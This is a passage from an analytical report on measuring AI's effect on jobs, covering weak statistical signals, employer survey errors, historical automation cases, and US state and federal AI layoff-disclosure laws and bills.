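The formal analysis covers only the 25 months from June 2022 to June 2024. With seven past months included, the equation has 15 coefficients. There are at most ten more observations than coefficients, so a few unusual months could determine the result.

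Cao and colleagues also ran many tests. Thirteen occupation groups, two sources of discussion, four outcomes and seven possible lags allow up to 728 combinations. If discussion predicted nothing, about 36 of these would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, and about seven would pass a 1% threshold. The paper doesn't appear to correct for this.

Luck probably doesn't fully explain the results. At the 1% threshold, the researchers describe about eight successes out of a possible 182 for job adverts, when luck alone should produce about two. But discussion surged after ChatGPT's release, just as adverts were falling from their pandemic peak. Two series that each keep moving in one direction can look related in a test like this even when they aren't.

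The lead times aren't stable enough to act on, either. They range from one month for healthcare adverts to seven for the arts, and the paper gives the lag for education as about seven months in one passage and one month in another. An observer who noticed a burst of discussion among teachers wouldn't know when to expect a change. They also wouldn't know whether to expect more jobs or fewer, because the reported tests show only whether discussion improves a prediction.

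The study's other method is closer to a real forecast. The researchers fitted their equations to ten months of data, predicted the outcome one or three months later, then moved forward a month and repeated this. They then checked whether including discussion made the forecasts more accurate than using the outcome's past alone. It did for several occupations, but 25 months of data allow at most 15 forecasts for each one. Anyone could now repeat this test on data since June 2024, using only the occupations and lags that worked the first time. If the same combinations worked again, discussion should be treated as a serious signal.

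### A hiring index that can rise when hiring falls

The OECD.AI hiring index measures how fast the hiring of people with AI skills is growing compared with all hiring:

index = growth in AI-skilled hiring − growth in all hiring

Suppose a country's employers hire 1,000 people with AI skills every year. If a recession cuts total hiring from 100,000 to 80,000 while AI-skilled hiring stays the same, the index rises by 20 points. Employment falls too, because employers are hiring fewer people. A chart of the index and employment would seem to show AI replacing workers, although the recession caused both changes.

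Bertamini and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind can't isolate the effect of AI hiring on employment. The relationship between the index and employment also depends on whether AI-skilled hiring reacts more or less strongly to the business cycle than other hiring does, and on any shocks, such as a collapse in investment, that hit AI hiring and employment together. It can therefore be negative when AI has no effect, or zero when the effect is large. Publishing the number of hires behind the index would remove the distortion from the business cycle, but not the distortion from shared shocks.

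The researchers also ran the comparison on 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024. When the index was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 0.5 percentage points lower. But two or three countries accounted for most of this result, and the smallest effect the data could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as this estimate. In newer data running to 2025, the relationship disappeared when the researchers left out 2021, the year the European labour survey changed. They also couldn't rule out that the changes in employment came first.

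Other ratios used as signals, such as the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires, have the same weakness. Anyone who publishes a ratio as a warning should also publish the two numbers used to calculate it.

### What employers expected and what happened

Employers have overestimated how quickly AI would shrink their workforces. The consultancy McKinsey asked people at organisations using AI about its effect on workforce size in the summer of 2025 and again in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

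| AI's effect on the organisation's headcount | Expected in 2025 for the next year | Reported in 2026 for the past year | Expected in 2026 for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |

The samples differ somewhat from year to year, but the 552 people who answered both surveys gave answers that followed the same pattern. At most 14 of every 32 predictions of a cut (44%) came true, and that assumes every organisation that shrank had expected to. The true share is probably lower, since some of the cuts must have come as a surprise. The overestimate also appeared in every business function the survey covered.

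If the same ratio holds for the new expectations, about 17% of organisations would report a decrease in 2027. This rough correction is based on a single year and could be too low if AI agents have made cuts easier since, but it is still a better starting point than 39%.

Expectations also depend on who is asked. S&P Global's global business survey found a net balance of only −2 points for AI's effect on employment over the next 12 months. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, the share expecting increases minus the share expecting decreases is −29 points. McKinsey left out organisations that don't use AI, which may explain part of the difference.

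These surveys cover headcount, so they miss most avoided hires. A question about junior recruitment would capture more of them. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports a PwC finding that 49% of chief executives expect AI to reduce junior hiring over the next three years, while 12% expect this for senior hiring. It also cites an official projection that AI tools will help to cut 752,100 American office and administrative jobs by 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a supplement to those projections, describes AI's employment effects as highly uncertain.

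### What happened after earlier falls in entry

Two well-studied cases of automation don't support a rule that recruitment usually falls a few years before layoffs. Without such a rule, we can't use the drop in junior hiring to predict when layoffs might follow.

German manufacturers installed large numbers of industrial robots between 1994 and 2014. The economist Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs but didn't make existing workers more likely to lose theirs. Many of those workers moved to a different occupation with the same employer. The whole loss came from fewer new jobs for young people entering the labour market, and growth in business services offset it. Over those twenty years, the fall in hiring of young people was not followed by a rise in layoffs.

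Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the US network. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because secretarial and service work grew. But ten years after the change, women who had been operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or out of work.

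A factory that adds robots gradually can move people to other tasks as colleagues retire. When a telephone exchange adopted mechanical switching, most of its operators' work disappeared at once, far more than a year's resignations could offset. The speed of the change therefore seems to predict layoffs better than the fall in hiring does.

Reduced entry does have one consequence with a more predictable delay, which is a later shortage of experienced people. Gan models the number of senior staff like this:

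seniors next year = (1 − d) × seniors this year + m × beginners L years ago

Here, d is the share of seniors who leave each year, m is the share of beginners who eventually become senior, and L is how many years that takes. If L is ten, a cut in junior hiring in 2026 has no effect on the number of seniors until 2036, so a company that tracks only that number would miss the problem for a decade. If 3.3% of seniors leave each year, half of the eventual fall will have happened by about 2057, 21 years after it begins. These values are illustrative, but the delay itself follows from the years it takes to train an expert.

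### Ranking the signals

The ranking below is a judgement, because nobody has measured a false-alarm rate for any of these signals. Lead time is how long a signal appears before a clear fall in the number of people doing the work.

| Rank | Signal | Lead time | False alarms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer's own records of workload, AI's share of it and approved posts | Possibly a year or more | Probably few | No published test |
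| 2 | Junior hiring at firms known to have bought an AI tool | A year or more | Few if the timing of the purchase was close to accidental, otherwise many | One strong study, of programmers at large companies |
| 3 | Employment of young people in exposed occupations | Unknown | Many when hiring is weak | Large payroll samples, but part of the gap has other causes |
| 4 | AI usage logs, without the employer's workload | Possibly months | Many, since AI also does new work | A match with job losses over the same period |
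| 5 | New job adverts | Days to about a year | Many | A few companies chosen after they announced cuts |
| 6 | AI spending | Unknown | Many, since prices and billing change | A fall in freelance spending that may have begun earlier |
| 7 | Employers' expectations | One year | At least 56% of predicted cuts didn't happen | McKinsey's two surveys, and a similar error about layoffs in New York |
| 8 | Exposure scores | No fixed date | Many | Slower job growth, much of it an older trend |
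| 9 | Management layers and revenue per employee | Probably none | Many | Changes that began before generative AI |
| 10 | Online discussion | One to seven months claimed | Not counted | 25 months of data and hundreds of possible tests |
| 11 | Relative AI hiring index | None shown | Many, since a fall in other hiring can raise it | A relationship too weak for the data to confirm |

Employers' records rank first because they include the workload, although no one has tested how well they forecast. Employers' expectations are more useful than their accuracy suggests because their error is the best documented, and a forecast that is too high by a known amount can be corrected.

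Testing the top signal properly would take more data than one company has. Suppose a company tracks 100 functions, AI absorbs ten of them, and the signal catches eight. The true catch rate could then be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If the company tracked 1,000 functions and the signal caught 80 of the 100 that AI absorbed, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Few employers have 1,000 functions, so several would have to pool their records, using the same definitions and including functions where the signal appeared but AI did not absorb the work.

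## Who could require organisations to report these changes?

An employer's own records are the most promising signal, but testing them would require many employers to pool their figures under the same definitions. Few have any reason to volunteer, so a government would probably have to make them. Connecticut and California passed laws in 2026 that require employers to disclose when AI is behind a mass layoff, but neither law requires them to report posts they leave empty. A New York bill and a bill in Congress would require this, but neither appears to have become law by early December.

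### Who holds the records, and what they stand to gain

Employers hold the most useful records: approved vacancies, hires, departures and workload. But they also have reasons to overstate or understate the figures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, cites a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers in which 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The same employers may prefer not to mention AI on a form for the labour department.

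AI developers hold the usage logs for their products. They benefit when those products look capable of doing people's work, especially while they are selling shares, but not when the public blames them for unemployment. Payment companies such as Ramp can see what firms spend on AI and on freelancers. Ramp also sells tools for controlling company spending, so alarming AI costs are probably good for its business. The main American laws and bills on AI and jobs put the duty to report on employers, not on AI developers or payment companies.

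### Layoff notices that ask about AI

In 2025, New York began requiring employers to disclose in their layoff notices whether AI is related to the layoffs. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer cited AI in the following year. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, counted more than 160 notices by mid-2026. If AI had played a part in 2% of those layoffs and every employer had answered truthfully, the chance that none of the 160 notices mentioned it would be only about 4%.

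Nationally, employers blamed AI for about 21% of the job cuts they announced in 2026. A few large companies account for much of that total, so the share in New York's notices could differ, but zero is hard to believe. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the state hasn't made clear what counts or whether employers must answer. Until it does, he said, the checkbox will mean little.

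Connecticut's rule took effect on 1 October 2026. Employers filing a layoff notice must tell the state whether the job cuts are related to AI or "another technological change", according to Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). A "yes" could therefore refer to AI or to other technology, such as a new conveyor belt.

California requires much more. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the law, which the governor signed on 30 September. The law applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must report how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, the occupations and places affected, the job functions to be automated, and the type of system in use. The state will publish a quarterly summary. The enacted text doesn't set a start date, and Californian laws without one normally take effect the following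 January, though Giella gives the date as July 2027.

Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the state's thresholds for layoff notices unchanged. An employer still files a notice only if it closes, relocates or lays off at least 50 people within 30 days, so the invoice company would not file one.

### The hiring notice that California dropped

Earlier drafts of the Californian bill would have covered unfilled posts. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, they required employers to give notice whenever they carried out a "technological cessation in hiring". This means permanently ending recruitment or contracting for an occupation or position because of AI or other automation, even if some people still work in it. The employer would have had to report how many recently occupied positions it had decided not to fill,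 what work those positions involved, and which company supplied the technology.

The legislature removed this duty before passing the bill. The definition remains only in an instruction to the state's employment department to report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The department may recommend a notice requirement in that report, but it can also satisfy the law by summarising existing research.

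Even the dropped notice would have missed most changes of this kind. The 1,000-person team that cut its yearly hires from 200 to 74 hadn't ended recruitment for any occupation. The invoice manager could truthfully say she might advertise again if the software didn't work well enough.

### New York's unsigned bill

New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), any business operating in the state would have to report each March if it employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded. It would estimate three numbers for the previous calendar year:

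- employees displaced, or working shorter hours, because of AI;
- employees hired, or working longer hours, because of AI;
- previously filled positions that it had decided not to fill "due in full or in part" to AI.

The business would also describe what it uses AI for, how often and for how long, and how people oversee it. The labour department would publish totals by sector, location and company size. A business that failed to report would face a penalty of up to $500 a day, but the department would waive or reduce the penalty if the business corrected the failure within 90 days.

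Because the wording covers only posts "previously filled", the employer wouldn't report 50 of the 126 hires that the 1,000-person team avoided. Those 50 were for new posts to handle growth. A fast-growing company like Anthropic could avoid hundreds of such hires and truthfully report none.

Governor Kathy Hochul doesn't appear to have signed or vetoed the bill by early December. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) warns that bills passed in June might never formally reach her, and that the uncertainty could last until the end of the year. In November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she thought it might violate free-speech protections because it covered artistic content. That objection doesn't obviously apply to a staffing report. But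 CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* says she has vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business.

If New York's governor signs the bill, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. They would cover 2026, so employers would have to reconstruct decisions that many had no reason to write down.

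### Congress and Europe

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. The Senate bill also covers positions that an employer decides not to fill because of AI. Three House members introduced their own version in June 2026. In December, Giella still listed the measure among the bills before Congress. It will lapse unless it passes before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027.

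European rules resemble the American rules on layoff notices. A 1998 EU directive requires employers planning collective redundancies to tell the authorities why, and Britain requires notice of 20 or more redundancies within 90 days at one workplace. Neither rule covers a post left unfilled after its holder leaves.

### Can an employer truthfully report a hire it didn't make?

Reporting a hire as avoided means claiming that it would otherwise have happened. Suppose an invoice clerk resigns just as the AI system takes over one clerk's worth of matching and a fall in orders removes the same amount of work. Either change alone would have persuaded the manager not to replace her. The post would have stayed empty without the AI system, and also without the fall in orders, so neither counts as the cause under the usual test of asking what would have happened without it. The manager's answer to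 whether AI avoided a hire then depends on how the question is worded.

| Wording | Where it appears | Would the manager count the post? |
|---|---|---|
| "Caused in whole" by AI | An earlier draft of California's bill | No |
| "In whole or in substantial part" | California's law, for layoffs | She could defend either answer |
| "Due in full or in part" | New York's bill | Probably yes |

A California Assembly committee accepted that hardly any layoff would be due to AI alone, and widened the bill's wording.

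In a large team, uncertainty about how much work AI does affects the estimate of missing hires more than overlapping causes do. Suppose the 1,000-person team planned for 5% growth and 200 hires, but its workload didn't grow. AI took over 12% of the work, and the team hired 30 people. Of the 170 missing hires, AI accounts for 120 or 126, a difference of only six, depending on whether the employer allows for the lack of growth before or after AI. But if the employer knows only that AI does between 8% and 14% of the work, its estimate ranges from 80 to 140, even when it allows for the lack of growth first.

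I think an employer can answer honestly if it has a dated staffing plan, a count of the workload and a record of what the AI did. The invoice company could easily keep all three. A start-up that has used AI from its first day has no such plan, and can only guess how many people it would employ without it.

The baseline also becomes less useful over time. Next year the invoice company will budget for eight clerks. If nobody leaves, it will report no unfilled posts, even though the AI is still doing the work of four people.

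### Asking for reasons or asking for counts

A different kind of rule would require employers to report, for each function, only how many vacancies they closed, how many departures they didn't replace and how much they spent on AI, without giving their motives. Three companies that each had twelve invoice clerks, lost four and replaced none would all report four unreplaced departures, even if their reasons differed.

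| What happened | Departures not replaced | AI spending a month | Invoices a month | Reasons the company might give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI took over a third of the checking | 4 | $4,000 | 12,000 | AI, or "efficiency" |
| Orders fell by a third | 4 | $0 | 8,000 | Weak sales, or AI if investors are listening |
| An outside firm took over a third of the checking | 4 | $0 | 12,000 | "Restructuring" |

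The counts distinguish the three companies regardless of the reasons they give, but only because the table includes the workload. If the second company had also spent $4,000 a month on a useless AI system, its departures and AI spending would match the first company's. A rule based on counts should therefore require employers to report invoices handled, calls answered or whatever else the function produces. This would also reveal the growth posts that New York's bill misses, because the employer would report more work with fewer people.

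Counts of vacancies and AI spending can also be unreliable, because an employer can move a vacancy to another department or advertise it under a new title, and may not know how much of its accounting software bill pays for AI. But an inspector can check these figures against the payroll and the ledger. The inspector can't verify why a manager left a post empty unless the manager wrote down the reason at the time.

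I would require organisations to report the counts and let them add reasons if they wish. A manager sometimes knows something the counts don't show, such as that she had already decided to close the post before the AI arrived.

### The case against making employers report

The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* makes the fullest case against the New York bill. The Council argues that separating AI's effect from ordinary restructuring and market shifts is "statistically speculative and operationally impossible". It also objects that the labour department could add requirements at any time, that published reports might expose business methods to competitors, and that a federal law may soon replace any state rule.

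The difficulty of attributing staffing changes to AI is a strong argument against requiring companies to give reasons for them, but it hardly applies to a rule that asks only for counts, since a company already knows who left and whom it hired. The same difficulty affects company press releases that credit AI with a smaller payroll.

California's employment department expected an earlier, broader version of the state's bill to cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). These amounts are small for a state, but they leave out what employers would spend. Employers could easily spend more answering New York's questions about how often and how long they use AI than answering the questions about staff.

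Requiring employers to give reasons for layoffs can also make the information collected less reliable. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group complained that the Californian bill unfairly put duties on AI-related layoffs that didn't exist for other layoffs of the same size. Under the enacted law, an employer that blames AI must describe the functions and the technology, while one that blames the economy needn't, so blaming the economy is easier.

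### What a better rule might look like

Size thresholds would spare small firms the paperwork. New York's bill originally covered businesses with more than 100 employees, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) shows that a later draft lowered this to 50. Such thresholds could exclude some of the heaviest spenders on AI, because the firms in Ramp's data that spent the most on AI per employee averaged only 27 staff.

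Confidential filing with a statistical agency would ease much of the worry about trade secrets. American law already bars federal statistical agencies from using confidential survey answers against the firms that gave them, and agencies routinely withhold totals that would identify a single company. Employers would also have less to gain from slanting their answers if neither investors nor regulators could trace them. But staff and job seekers wouldn't learn what a particular employer was doing.

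Connecticut's separate rules on automated hiring tools let a company withhold a trade secret, but the company must say that it is doing so and on what basis, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). A similar rule for staffing reports would at least show whether a company had no changes to report or was withholding them.

Approved researchers could then link the filings to payroll records without seeing any names. The Danish chatbot study linked its surveys to government records in a similar way. Linking would let researchers compare firms in the same industry and year, instead of relying on each manager's guess about what would have happened without AI.

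### Official statistics in 2026

No regular official series appears to link firms' use of AI to their hiring and departures. California has come closest to starting one. An executive order of 21 May 2026 gave the state's employment department 90 days to launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment by sector, according to the Assembly committee. The dashboard is to use unemployment-insurance data. The wage records employers file for that insurance could show who joined and left each firm, but not which firms use AI, so the state would have to compare industries more exposed to AI with those less exposed. The study of 72 American industries found such comparisons too imprecise to detect a slow change.

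The US Census Bureau is better placed because it already asks businesses about AI every two weeks and holds state wage records, which it uses to count hires and departures. By linking the two, it could check whether firms that start using AI then replace fewer of the people who leave. It still couldn't tell how work within a function had changed, because the survey doesn't ask, for example, how many invoices arrived or who checked them.
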